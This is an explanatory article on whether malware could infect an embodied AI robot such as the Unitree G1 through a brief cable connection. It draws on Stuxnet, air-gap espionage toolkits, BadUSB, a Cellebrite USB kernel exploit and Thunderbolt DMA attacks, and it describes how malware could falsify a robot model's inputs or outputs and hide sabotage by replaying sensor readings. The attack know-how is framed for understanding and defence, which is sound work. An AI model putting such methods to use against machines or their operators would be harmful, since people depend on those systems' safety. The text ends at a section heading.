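# Whether a computer virus could be loaded into an embodied AI through a brief physical connection to an external computer

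## What is inside an embodied AI, and what would a virus have to reach?

An embodied AI is a machine with sensors and motors whose behaviour comes partly from a trained model. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and humanoids can all fit that description. Such a machine carries ordinary computers with ports, so somebody might be able to infect it, as they could an office PC, by plugging another computer into it for a few minutes. Whether that would work depends on what is inside the machine and which part an attacker would need to change.

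Malware is any program written to act against the wishes of a machine's owner. A virus, strictly speaking, is malware that copies itself into other files or programs. *Virus*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a condition that matters for robots: the copy runs when somebody runs the infected program. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without human help. According to IEEE, the engineering association, a worm is a complete working program, whereas a virus needs a carrier. People commonly call all of these viruses, and that loose sense is more useful for a robot because malware that never copies itself can still do everything an attacker wants from a single machine.

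### The computers in a Unitree G1

The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, is a humanoid robot that stands about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. It is a good example because outsiders have taken it apart. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, opened the chest and found a main board built around the Rockchip RK3588, an eight-core ARM processor, the type used in most phones. Memory, a storage chip and separate circuits that drive the motors sit beside it.

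The operating system on that board is Ubuntu 20.04, a widely used version of Linux, for 64-bit ARM processors (ARM64). The robot's programs exchange sensor readings and motor commands through middleware, which runs on top of Linux. The G1's middleware is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of libraries and tools. ROS 2 relies on DDS, a messaging standard in which one program publishes data on a named channel and any program subscribed to that channel receives it.

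The robot divides its work among about two dozen services, which are programs that run in the background. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 that start when the robot does, plus three for manual testing and one that Unitree has disabled. A master program launches networking and updates first, then initialisation, then the services that estimate the robot's posture, move its legs and hands, and handle speech. He measured the main motion controller using about one and a half processor cores and the voice service using more than a gigabyte of memory.

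None of these programs drives a motor directly. A program publishes the desired state of the joints on a DDS channel, and the motor electronics turn the command into current. According to Unitree, this channel controls every joint motor in the body except those of the hands. Unitree also says that readings from the motors reach the computer through a serial port, and that software then forwards them to DDS.

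The version for researchers, the G1-EDU, has a second computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX. This small module has eight ARM cores, a graphics processor suited to running neural networks and, according to Unitree, 16 gigabytes of memory. Unitree reserves the first computer, PC1, for its own motion control and lets customers program only the second, PC2. *Hardware*, by the G1 user zeulewan, identifies PC1 as the RK3588 board. Unitree's robot dog, the Go2, has a similar layout. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its main processor, a low-level motor controller and an internal network switch that connects an Orin NX. Other makers divide the work in the same way. AgiBot's *On-board Computer* lists three computers for the X2 Ultra humanoid and, for safety reasons, forbids customers to build or run their own programs on the one that controls motion.

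So infecting PC2 does not by itself infect PC1. But the separation gives only limited protection, because PC2 is designed to send movement commands and can send them for any program running on it, including malware.

### Weights do not run by themselves

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. A toy balancing model might have two weights, 20 and 4. Its inputs are the robot's lean, 0.10 radians, and how fast the lean is growing, 0.50 radians per second. The model's output is 20 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 = 4, which might stand for four newton-metres of torque at the ankle. The weights file holds only the numbers 20 and 4. Another program has to read the file, fetch the sensor values, do the arithmetic and pass on the result.

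That program is the inference runtime, the software that loads the weights and runs the model. In a set-up that zeulewan describes for the G1, the weights are in one file, a general-purpose program called ONNX Runtime loads them, and a second file holds settings such as how stiffly each joint should follow its command. For the Go2, LeggedGym-Ex's *Deploy to Real Robot*, a guide to a robot-training toolkit, says the surrounding code has to present sensor data in exactly the form used in training and match the motors' response to the one in simulation. An error or a deliberate change in this code can make the robot fall over even if the model is good.

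This is why "infecting the AI" usually means infecting the programs around it. A virus needs something that runs, and the weights are just a table of numbers, although some model file formats can also carry program code. Malware in the surrounding programs doesn't need to touch the weights. It can falsify what the model receives, replace what the model puts out, or load a different weights file. Huang and colleagues reached a similar view after testing the Go2, where the main risks lay in the infrastructure around the model. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), likewise traces much of these robots' exposure to ordinary Linux, ROS and software updates delivered over the network.

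The model may not be on the robot at all. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark, used a G1-EDU whose Orin handled perception and control. Four language models took turns directing the robot. Three ran in the cloud services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the fourth ran on a separate consumer graphics card. In *FRoM-W1* (2026), a workstation turned language instructions into motions, and a control model on the G1's Orin carried them out. In zeulewan's set-up, the walking model runs on a Mac connected to the robot by an Ethernet cable. Malware on that Mac could change how the robot walks without leaving any files on the robot.

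The part of the robot a virus would have to reach depends on the attacker's aim. Publishing messages on the middleware may be enough to make the robot move while the cable is in place. Changing the model's behaviour for longer requires write access to the weights, the runtime or the settings on whichever computer holds them. Malware with root, the Linux account that can read and change everything on a computer, has that access to any of these stored on the same computer. The hardest target is the firmware, low-level software stored in a device's own chips, which runs before or beneath the operating system.

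### Would malware from a Windows laptop run on a robot?

As a rule, an ordinary Windows program copied onto a G1 does nothing, for three separate reasons.

The first difference is the processor. Most Windows laptops have Intel or AMD chips, and programs compiled for them consist of instructions that an ARM chip cannot execute. The second is the operating system. To open a file or send a message, a Windows program calls functions that Windows provides, and Linux provides different ones. The third is the file format. Windows programs use a format called PE and Linux programs use one called ELF. Mayoral-Vilches identified the G1's master service as an ELF file for ARM. When somebody tries to start a Windows program on Linux, the system reads the first bytes of the file, finds no format it can load, and does not run it.

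The processor is the least dependable of these obstacles. *FRoM-W1* also used Unitree's larger H1, whose onboard computer has an Intel i7, and Unitree lists Intel chips for two of the three computers in its H2 Plus. An ordinary Linux program from an Intel laptop may run unchanged on such machines. Compatibility software can remove the other obstacles, but someone would have to install it on the robot first.

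Malware can get around all three. A script, which is a program stored as text that an interpreter carries out line by line, runs wherever the interpreter exists. Robots tend to have one. For example, Unitree supports Python for G1 development, and *Unitree G1*, a setup guide from the AI model host Hugging Face, has users install Python packages on the robot itself. A programmer can also cross-compile malware, which means using one kind of computer to produce a program for another kind, often by changing a setting. Criminals have done this for years with malware such as Mirai, which took over cameras and home routers in 2016 and circulated in versions for many processor types. A Windows program can also contain a Linux program as plain data and copy it to a robot once one is in reach.

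| What is on the laptop | What happens with a G1 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary Windows program | Does not start. The file can lie on the robot's storage and infect a Windows machine later, if somebody copies it there and opens it |
| A Linux program for Intel chips | Does not start on the G1's ARM chips; may run on a robot with an Intel computer |
| A script | Runs if the robot has the interpreter and the libraries that the script uses |
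| A Linux program cross-compiled for ARM64 | Runs, if it can get onto the robot and something starts it |
| A Windows program that sends network messages | Stays on the laptop, and can act on the robot only while the connection lasts |

As the last row shows, network messages have the same form whichever operating system sends them, so the need for compatibility restricts what malware can leave behind on a robot far more than what it can do during the connection.

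A robot that runs ordinary Linux is an easier target than a machine of unknown design. An attacker can practice on a board with the same chip, read the public manuals, and look up published flaws in old versions. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined ran the Foxy release of ROS 2, whose support ended in May 2023. Different makers also use some of the same components, so work done against one robot can partly carry over to another. Lenovo's *FAQ* for its own robots lists Ubuntu 20.04, ROS 2, the RK3588 and, on some models, the Orin NX.

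Mayoral-Vilches could reconstruct the structure of the master service partly because it was a standard Linux program that still contained 12,847 internal names, but he could not break one layer of Unitree's own encryption for configuration files because part of its design remained unknown. Obscurity slows attackers, but it is a poor defence to depend on because it lasts only until somebody works out the design. Familiar software also helps defenders, who can inspect it with well-tested tools. Even if attacks are easy to prepare, that doesn't show they have happened, and in 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

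### Three kinds of physical access

What an external computer can reach when plugged into a robot depends on the robot's state. If the robot is already running, the computer can communicate with whatever software is active. If the robot restarts with the cable attached, the computer may also reach the bootloader, which starts the operating system, or recovery mode, which lets another computer rewrite the robot's storage over a cable. Many of the operating system's defences are not yet active at that stage. If the robot's case is off, the ports matter much less because someone can connect directly to the components inside.

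| Situation | What the person does | What comes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to a running robot | Attaches a cable to an external port for a few minutes, with no restart and the case closed | The running services and the software that handles the port |
| Connection with a restart | Attaches a cable to an external port while rebooting the robot or putting it into recovery mode | Possibly the bootloader and the contents of storage as well |
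| Opened robot | Removes the case to get at the circuit boards | Storage chips, internal connectors and debugging contacts as well |

On the G1, the first situation involves two Ethernet sockets and four USB-C ports on the outside of the body. The third requires removing the chest cover, where Mayoral-Vilches found the main board with its connectors exposed. A result from one situation is weak evidence about another. For example, an attack that needs a screwdriver and an hour doesn't show that a visitor with a cable could do the same in two minutes.

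### A prepared device and a laptop plugged in good faith

Whether a virus could be loaded also depends on what is at the other end of the cable. A prepared device is hardware that an attacker has built or programmed to attack whatever it is plugged into. It may look like a memory stick or a charger. Its maker can choose the target, test on an identical robot and fix any compatibility problems in advance. The G1's USB-C ports suit such a device because they work in host mode, which lets a computer accept accessories.

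An ordinary infected computer is a less capable threat, but it is much more likely to be connected to the robot. Unitree invites developers to connect their own Ubuntu PC to the Ethernet port on the robot's shoulder. Hugging Face's guide tells users to connect a laptop to the G1 by Ethernet, log in to the robot, share the laptop's internet connection with it and install software. To infect the robot, malware already on that laptop has to search for other connected devices, detect the robot and have a method that works on it, and a program written to steal banking passwords from Windows users does none of these things.

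The developer's laptop poses a greater risk than the Windows one. It often runs Ubuntu, like the robot, and its owner is about to log in to the robot with permission to install software. Malware on the laptop could wait for that login and use it. If an attacker infected the laptop on purpose, knowing what its owner works on, the attacker would have most of the advantages of a prepared device, and the owner would connect it without knowing it was infected.

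### Hashes and signatures

One of the two tools engineers use to check whether any of these files has changed is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if any bit of the data changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba. The fingerprint of "Hello", which differs by one bit in the computer's encoding, begins 185f8db3. The same method works on a weights file of several gigabytes. An engineer records the hash when the file is known to be good, then computes it again later and compares the two. This check fails if an attacker replaces both the file and the recorded hash.

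A digital signature deals with that problem. It is a code showing that the holder of a secret key approved the data and that the data has not changed since. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, the manufacturer keeps the number 7 secret and publishes 33 and 3. Suppose the hash of a software update is 4. The manufacturer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The robot raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash of the update it received. If somebody alters the update so that its hash becomes 9, the signature still gives 4, and the robot can reject the file. Making a valid signature for 9 requires the secret number. Anyone can find it in the toy version, because 33 is obviously 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits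 that nobody knows how to factor in a useful time.

A signature proves only that an update was approved, and a careless manufacturer can sign a harmful one. The program that checks the signature must also be one the attacker has not replaced. Secure boot is designed to prevent such a replacement from running, by having each stage of start-up check the next stage's signature before running it. Even then, a check covers only the files it examines. The weights of the toy balancing model could still be 20 and 4, with a valid signature, while an altered program multiplies the model's result by minus one before it reaches the ankle.

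## Have machines without a network connection been infected this way before?

Yes, this has happened many times, and at least once the attackers were trying to break machinery. Organisations protect the computers they worry about most with an air gap, which means those computers have no network link to the outside world. People still have to bring files and updates to them, usually on a USB drive or a laptop, which can also carry malware. The case most like an infected robot is Stuxnet, a worm that the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported in June 2010.

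### How Stuxnet reached computers that were never online

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the equipment. A controller has no screen or keyboard, so an engineer connects it by data cable to a Windows PC and programs it with Siemens software called Step 7. The controller keeps working after the engineer unplugs the PC.

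Every copy of the Stuxnet worm kept a log of the computers it had infected, so Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) could partly retrace its path in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec. From 3,280 samples they traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of the five, in May 2010, somebody put the same infected USB drive into three computers.

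Inside an organisation, the worm spread over the local network and copied itself onto USB drives. From March 2010 it used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let a program on a drive start without anyone opening it. Falliere and colleagues think a USB drive probably carried the worm on the last step, to an engineer's PC that was never connected to an untrusted network. They call this speculation because they inferred it from what the code could do.

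Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, gives people a larger role in the infection. In his reconstruction, the attackers infected contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, and the contractors carried their laptops and USB drives past the guards and connected them to the most critical systems. An early version of Stuxnet could not spread by itself, so somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or pass on an infected Step 7 project file, perhaps on a USB drive. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, also found that this version spread only through project files, and that it was circulating by November 2007 or earlier. Langner suggests that the attackers added self-copying later because they had lost direct access to the people who could bring the malware in.

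### What happened when an engineer connected to a controller

On a PC with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the file of shared functions that Step 7 uses to communicate with a controller. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the original file's 109 functions on to the original and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read and write the controller's program. An engineer using the PC would have noticed nothing unusual.

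The malware then checked whether the cable led to a particular model of controller, attached to at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set the speed of a motor) from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. If the equipment did not match, this part of the malware did not alter the controller. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the infected computers cannot have had any connection with a centrifuge.

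If the equipment matched, Stuxnet inserted code ahead of the controller's main program. This code was in the controller's language, which Windows cannot run, and the worm carried it as data inside a Windows program. The incompatibility that stops an ordinary Windows program from starting on a robot did not protect Natanz, because the attackers had prepared code for both the Windows computer and the controller.

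The inserted code first monitored the motors during normal operation for about 13 days. It counted speed reports from 1,187,136 up to 2,299,104, at a rate of at most 60 a minute. After each attack the count restarted from zero, so later waits lasted nearly 27 days. Falliere and colleagues give the speeds as electrical frequencies, and multiplying by 60 converts them to the revolutions per minute that Langner uses.

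| Phase | Frequency | Revolutions per minute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, as the code expected it | 807 to 1,210 Hz | 48,420 to 72,600 | About 13 days, later about 27 |
| First attack | 1,410 Hz | 84,600 | 15 minutes |
| Second attack | 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz | 120, then 63,840 | About 50 minutes in all |

The two attacks then alternated. Running too fast presses the gas harder against the rotor wall. Slowing down is harmful because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds below its normal one. Langner says it can break each time it passes through one of these speeds, whether slowing down or speeding back up.

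The early version raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges instead. The centrifuges at Natanz ran in groups of 164, with valves that isolated broken ones and let out excess gas. The malware closed valves so that gas kept entering a group but could not leave. Langner believes it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices controlling the exhaust valves treated any pressure as normal. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early, since destroying hundreds at once would have exposed the attack.

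### What the operators saw

The best-known detail about Stuxnet, that it played back recorded normal readings during the attack, is accurate for the pressure attack. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and fed them in a loop to the controller's legitimate program. That program kept running and issuing commands, but its readings were false and its commands no longer reached the valves. Langner (2011) reported that Symantec's updated dossier had confirmed his finding of pre-recorded inputs.

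The two analyses disagree about how the speed attack was hidden from operators. Falliere and colleagues write that Stuxnet stored the earlier frequencies and supplied them to the monitoring software through the file it had replaced on the PC. Langner calls this a common misconception. In his account, the malware suspended the controller's normal program, which stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory, so the screens kept displaying the last normal values. Either way, an operator would have seen a steady, normal speed. But the difference matters for detecting such an attack, because a clean PC would have shown the real speeds in the first account and the same outdated values in the second.

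Stuxnet also hid its code. When an engineer used an infected PC to read back the controller's program, Stuxnet's replacement file returned a copy without that code. An engineer using an uninfected PC could have seen the changes. Langner also points out that anybody in the hall who took off their ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again.

It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner estimates that it delayed Iran's programme by two years, but he also says that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's recorded problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The code is good evidence of what the attackers built and intended, but much weaker evidence of how well it worked.

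### How far the comparison with a robot goes

Stuxnet is the closest precedent because it reached the controller through an engineer's computer. The controller accepted new programs from that computer because this was the normal way to program it. When somebody connected the two for a legitimate job, Stuxnet inserted code that changed the machine's physical behaviour and stayed in the controller after the engineer unplugged the cable. A developer who connects a laptop to a G1 and logs in to install software is in much the same position.

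Langner adds that Stuxnet did not need to exploit any programming errors in the controller. It used features that Siemens had provided on purpose. A manufacturer can fix an error with an update, but he expected such features to stay in use for years. Robots for developers have similar features, such as the programmable second computer in a G1-EDU.

Stuxnet is a weaker precedent on timing, because it does not prove that a few minutes of connection are enough. In the version Symantec analysed, the routine that infected controllers ran every 15 minutes, so a five-minute connection could have fallen between two attempts. Symantec also reported that the infected PC had to stay connected for Stuxnet to show false speeds. Neither limit is unavoidable, and an attacker who expected a short connection would write the routine differently.

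An attack on a commercial robot would also cost less to develop than Stuxnet did. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner thinks the attackers must have tested it on a working copy of a centrifuge group, filled with real uranium gas. Someone attacking a commercial robot can buy one to test on. Langner argued in 2013 that later attackers would avoid unique targets like Natanz and prefer power stations and chemical plants, which use standard products from a few suppliers. The same reasoning applies to robots that share a processor board and an operating system.

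A controller infected with Stuxnet could not pass it on, because it held only the sabotage code and not the code that spreads the worm. A robot running ordinary Linux can store both, so it could in principle infect the next laptop connected to it.

### Seventeen toolkits for isolated networks

Stuxnet is unusual in having attacked machinery, but many other malware programs have also crossed air gaps. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all the publicly known malware toolkits built for isolated networks and counted 17, four of which had emerged in the first half of 2020. All of them attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Their purpose was espionage, although at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET attributed them all to advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's term for skilled and patient attackers who often work for a government.

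The toolkits differed in how they got a program to start on the isolated computer. Some exploited a flaw so that nobody had to do anything after inserting the drive. Others tricked an unsuspecting user into opening a disguised file or installer, and others needed somebody working for the attackers to start the program by hand. More than three quarters of the toolkits relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows' automatic start feature for removable drives, either to get in or to spread further. Academic researchers have demonstrated many ways to move data out of isolated computers without a drive, but ESET found no confirmed use of them in a real attack.

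ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes two attacks by an espionage group. GoldenJackal attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019 and, with a different set of tools, a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

The embassy attack required a USB drive to make several trips between an internet-connected PC and an isolated one. Malware on the connected PC copied itself onto any drive that somebody inserted. At the isolated PC, a user clicked on a program disguised as a folder, which collected information about the PC and saved it to the drive. When the drive was back in the connected PC, the malware sent this information to the attackers' server and received more programs to put on the drive. Those programs ran without a click when somebody next inserted the drive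 into the isolated PC, because the malware was already active there. ESET never saw the component that first copied itself to the drives, and inferred its behaviour from a similar tool that the group used later. ESET also could not establish how the group infected the first PC.

GoldenJackal's first connection to the isolated computer gave it little more than initial access, and someone had to bring the drive back before it could do anything useful. Stuxnet carried everything it needed, so one successful connection could be enough. If an attacker could connect to a robot only once, the malware would also have to carry everything it needed, unless the robot had its own network connection. Many robots do, and the malware could then get its instructions over the network after the cable is unplugged.

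All 17 toolkits in ESET's review attacked Windows, so the review offers no precedent for infecting a Linux machine across an air gap. That does not mean Linux is hard to infect. Spies attack the computers on which diplomats and officials keep their documents, and those mostly run Windows. Mirai infected cameras and routers that ran Linux, though it reached them over networks and not by USB drive.

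### Would anybody plug in a strange drive?

Most of these attacks depend on someone inserting a drive. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues measured how readily people do this. In April 2015 they left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign campus, in car parks, corridors, classrooms, common areas and outdoors. Some drives were unlabelled, some had keys attached, some had a return address, and others were marked "confidential" or as containing exam solutions.

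The files on the drives were web pages disguised as documents and photographs. When someone opened one on a computer with internet access, the page fetched an image from the researchers' server, which recorded that the file had been opened. The drives ran no code on anyone's computer.

People opened files on 135 of the drives, or 45 per cent. The first connection came within six minutes of a drop, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours. By the end, 290 drives (98 per cent) were gone from where the researchers had left them. The paper gives the success rate as 45 to 98 per cent, but the lower figure is more reliable because the upper one assumes that everybody who took a drive also plugged it in, which nobody checked.

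Labels meant to tempt people made no clear difference. People opened files on 29 per cent of the drives with a return address and 45 per cent of the unlabelled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the finders who answered a survey, 68 per cent said they had wanted to find the owner and 18 per cent said they were curious. The survey also found that 68 per cent had taken no precautions.

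The researchers counted opened files, not infections. They note that Windows had already stopped running programs automatically from USB drives, so an attacker would have needed a further trick or flaw. The people who found the drives also used whatever computer they had to hand, and no one has run the same test with robots. A found drive seems more likely to be plugged into a developer's laptop than into a robot, which would make the laptop the route in, as at Natanz.

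### The cases nobody finds

These numbers include only attacks that somebody discovered, and discovery can take years. In 2007 somebody uploaded a sample of the early Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, and no antivirus company understood what it was. ESET first publicly described GoldenJackal's embassy tools five years after the attack. The company says this was partly because it finds new malware through reports that its products send from customers' computers, and an isolated computer sends none.

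ESET also counted only malware that had a hidden way of passing information between the isolated computer and the attacker. A program that reached an isolated computer, did its damage and sent nothing back would not be among the 17, and neither would an ordinary virus that got there by accident. This helps to explain why the list consists almost entirely of espionage by well-funded groups, and it makes the list a poor guide to how often less ambitious infections happen.

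In 2025, Surve and colleagues found no public record of an infected humanoid, and none of the air-gap cases involves a robot. How reassuring this is depends on how likely people would be to notice and report an infection. If, for illustration, each infected humanoid had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public knowledge, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of ten infections would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With a hundred infections, it would be below 1 per cent. On those assumptions, the lack of reports is good evidence against widespread infection but very weak evidence against a handful of cases.

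## What can a connected computer do in the first seconds?

The malware that crossed air gaps mostly relied on how Windows handled newly inserted drives. Linux handles drives differently, but it also starts responding as soon as a device is connected, before anyone enters a password. What an attacker can do next depends on the port and the software that responds to the device.

### What happens when somebody attaches a USB cable

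Every USB connection has a host, usually a computer, which controls the traffic on the cable. A keyboard, for example, sends a letter only when the host requests one. *The Impostor Among US(B)* (Dumitru, Genkin and colleagues, 2023) describes the layout as a tree, with the host at the root, hubs at the branching points and devices as the leaves. Two ordinary computers joined by a plain USB cable usually exchange nothing, because each can only act as the host and a tree has only one root.

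When a device is connected, the host gives it an address and requests its description. This includes ID numbers for the maker and product, and the type of device, such as storage, keyboard or network adapter. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses the description to choose a driver, the code that operates that kind of hardware. The driver then sets up the device and makes it available to other programs. This normally takes a second or two, and it happens even if nobody has logged in, because people need to be able to type their password on a newly attached keyboard.

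By default, Linux authorises every USB device. Perez-Gonzalez (2007), in *Authorizing (or not) your USB devices to connect to the system*, documents an option that keeps new devices unusable until root approves them. He also warns that anybody with the right development kit can fake a device's description, so a device that identifies itself as a webcam may be something else.

The USB-C ports on a G1 work in host mode, so an attack through them has to come from a USB device. Most laptops cannot act as one, so an attacker would usually need a specially prepared device. According to NVIDIA, one port on the Jetson AGX Orin Developer Kit can make the Orin act as the device when someone attaches a PC, which lets an ordinary laptop communicate with it. That board is from the same family as the second computer in a G1-EDU.

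### Files that open by themselves

A malicious file on a memory stick does nothing until a program opens it. The Linux kernel has no equivalent of the automatic start feature that Windows malware used. It recognises the stick as storage, but another program has to make the files visible. Desktop versions of Ubuntu include a program that does this for a logged-in user, but a robot without a screen often doesn't run one.

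The main exception is a robot with a program that searches every new stick for updates, maps or settings. If that program installs whatever it finds, somebody with a stick can infect the running robot without opening its case. The manufacturer can prevent this by making the program verify a digital signature before installing anything. The code that reads the stick's file system can also contain the kinds of errors found in other drivers.

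### A memory stick that types

A memory stick contains a controller chip with its own firmware. Nohl and Lell (2014), in *BadUSB*, reprogrammed such chips so that a stick could present itself as another type of device. SRLabs, their security company, explains that a reprogrammed device can act as a keyboard and issue commands as the logged-in user. Scanning the files on the stick would not reveal the malware, because it is in the controller's firmware.

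The attack was possible because very common controller chips accepted new firmware from anyone. *The Fundamental Insecurity of USB* (Schneier, 2014) describes the missing defence, which is to check that new firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Without this check, malware on a PC can reprogram a USB stick, which can then infect the next PC. Nohl and Lell demonstrated a USB virus that copied itself this way.

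A fake keyboard typing 100 characters a second can enter a 300-character command in three seconds, but the command will run only if the keystrokes reach a logged-in session. On an office PC the owner is usually logged in. On a robot without a screen, the keystrokes would typically reach a login prompt, so the attacker would need a password unless a developer had set the computer to log in automatically. The computer also sends nothing back to a keyboard except a few signals for lights such as caps lock, so the attacker has to know in advance what state the robot will be in.

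In 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, showed that an ordinary device can be made malicious after it is plugged in. Two models of Lenovo webcam ran Linux and did not validate new firmware, so an attacker who had taken over a computer remotely could reprogram the attached webcam to inject keystrokes. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, attributes the problem to improper signature checking and lists firmware before version 4.8.0 as affected. An infected laptop cannot act as a keyboard when connected to a robot's host-mode port, but malware on it might reprogram an accessory that somebody later moves to the robot.

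A robot can refuse unknown keyboards, but if it identifies devices by the descriptions they send, a malicious device can get past it by copying an approved description. *The Impostor Among US(B)* describes another kind of attack, in which a malicious device plugged into the same hub as a trusted one injects data that appears to come from the trusted device. This worked on 14 of the 29 hubs tested. One version replaced the contents of files while a computer was installing its operating system from a USB disk, so even a reinstallation can be compromised if a malicious device is plugged into the same hub.

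### Flaws in drivers

A driver has to process whatever a device sends, so an error in the driver can let the device take over a computer without anyone entering a password or opening a file. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite Zero-Day Exploit Used to Target Phone of Serbian Student Activist* (2025) documents such a case. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw before the software's developers have fixed it.

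On 25 December 2024, men in plain clothes took a 23-year-old student to a police station in Belgrade. He switched off his phone, a Samsung Galaxy A32, and handed it over. Amnesty later examined the phone and found clear evidence that somebody had attacked it with a product from Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools extract data from phones. Somebody switched the phone on at 20:22 and connected the equipment at 20:24:37. By 20:28:38, four minutes and one second later, the attackers were running code as root. Amnesty's timeline shows no restart in between. They had unlocked the screen by 20:37.

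The equipment imitated a webcam, two sound cards, a touch pad and a mouse. All five reported the same version number, which Amnesty treats as a strong sign of imitation. The Linux kernel has special code for each of these products because they differ from the standard in some way. Such code accumulates over the years and gets little testing. The code for the webcam dates from 2010.

Researchers at Google studied Amnesty's evidence and identified three flaws that the attackers had probably used. The webcam driver allowed a malicious device to make the kernel write beyond the memory reserved for the device's data. The sound-card driver read the device's description a second time without checking that it matched the first. If the first description lists two configurations, the kernel reserves room for two records. If the second lists five, code that later works through all five will treat three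 records' worth of unrelated memory as if it belonged to the device. The touch-pad driver could reveal leftover contents of kernel memory, which can help an attacker work out which memory addresses to target.

Attacks like this often need several attempts. The fake mouse connected at least 42 times, perhaps to arrange the contents of memory or to trigger the flaw. Amnesty could not tell whether every imitated device contributed to the successful attack. Gaining root access was not enough either. When somebody tried to install an app about half an hour later, a request for a PIN or fingerprint appears to have blocked it. More restarts and attacks followed that evening, and the phone still showed traces of activity at 21:58.

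The case matters for robots because Android and Ubuntu both use the Linux kernel, and robot makers have good reason to keep its drivers for cameras and microphones. Amnesty International says the same flaws could leave Linux-based embedded devices open to attack, although it found no evidence that anyone had built this exploit chain for them. An equivalent attack on a robot could go through an external port while the robot was running and its casing was closed.

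However, an exploit for one kernel may not work on another, because the memory layout differs between versions and processors. The traces suggest that even Cellebrite's equipment tried several related attacks on this phone. This development work makes more sense for a phone sold in huge numbers than for a humanoid sold in thousands. But a phone's lock screen is designed to keep out a stranger who is holding it, and many robots have no comparable defence.

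Linux developers have fixed all three flaws, but a robot benefits only after its manufacturer or owner installs the fixed kernel. Amnesty also suggests blocking new USB devices while a phone is locked, and a robot could do the same whenever nobody is servicing it.

### Direct access to memory

An ordinary USB device sends messages, and software on the computer controls where they go in memory. Some other devices read and write the computer's memory themselves, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Network and graphics cards do this for speed. They usually connect through PCI Express (PCIe), a high-speed link inside the case. Thunderbolt extends PCIe to an external cable. Since its third version, Thunderbolt has used the USB-C connector, so a port that looks like a charging socket may give a device access to memory.

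If nothing limits its access to memory, a malicious device can copy out passwords or overwrite parts of the kernel. The defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which ARM calls a System MMU. It sits between devices and memory and blocks requests for any address the operating system has not opened to that device.

In 2019 Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues showed in *Thunderclap* how an attacker could get around this protection. They built hardware that behaved like a working network card and hid it in a docking station, and they disguised other versions as chargers and projectors. The fake card exploited the fact that an operating system has to share some memory with a network card. An IOMMU typically grants access in pages of 4,096 bytes, so if a page contains a 1,500-byte network message, the card can also read the other 2,596 bytes, which may include private data. Some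 systems also left a page open after the transfer had finished, when the memory might already be in use for something else.

Markettos and colleagues got past the IOMMU on vulnerable versions of macOS, FreeBSD and Linux within seconds of connecting. In one attack they opened a command line with root access. Windows used the IOMMU only in limited cases at the time. Apple, Microsoft and Intel issued updates, which the researchers describe as a partial solution.

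Thunderspy, a set of attacks published by Björn Ruytenberg in 2020, requires more access. The attacker needs a screwdriver, some portable hardware and five minutes alone with the computer, so for a robot it would count as an attack on an opened machine. The attacker can rewrite the Thunderbolt controller's firmware to disable the port's security settings, then connect a device and use DMA even if the computer is locked.

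Ruytenberg says that Kernel DMA Protection, which uses the IOMMU and became available on some computers in 2019, stops only part of this. Intel told Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, that nobody had successfully demonstrated the attack on computers with the protection enabled. Ruytenberg agrees that the protection prevents further harm through DMA, but he is concerned that the other flaws still allow attacks similar to BadUSB. Intel's *More Information on Thunderbolt™ Security Research Published by Eindhoven University* (2020) also stresses that these are invasive physical attacks.

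Many robots have no external port that allows DMA. Markettos and colleagues note that an attacker limited to plain USB would first have to compromise the USB controller, which they did not attempt. The USB ports that NVIDIA lists for its AGX Orin kit run at 5 or 10 gigabits per second, and none of them is Thunderbolt. A robot with an Intel computer is more likely to have Thunderbolt, and the owner can check for a lightning symbol beside the port. An attacker who opens the case may be able to use DMA through an internal PCIe slot, which many boards have for storage or a wireless card.

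### The network port for maintenance

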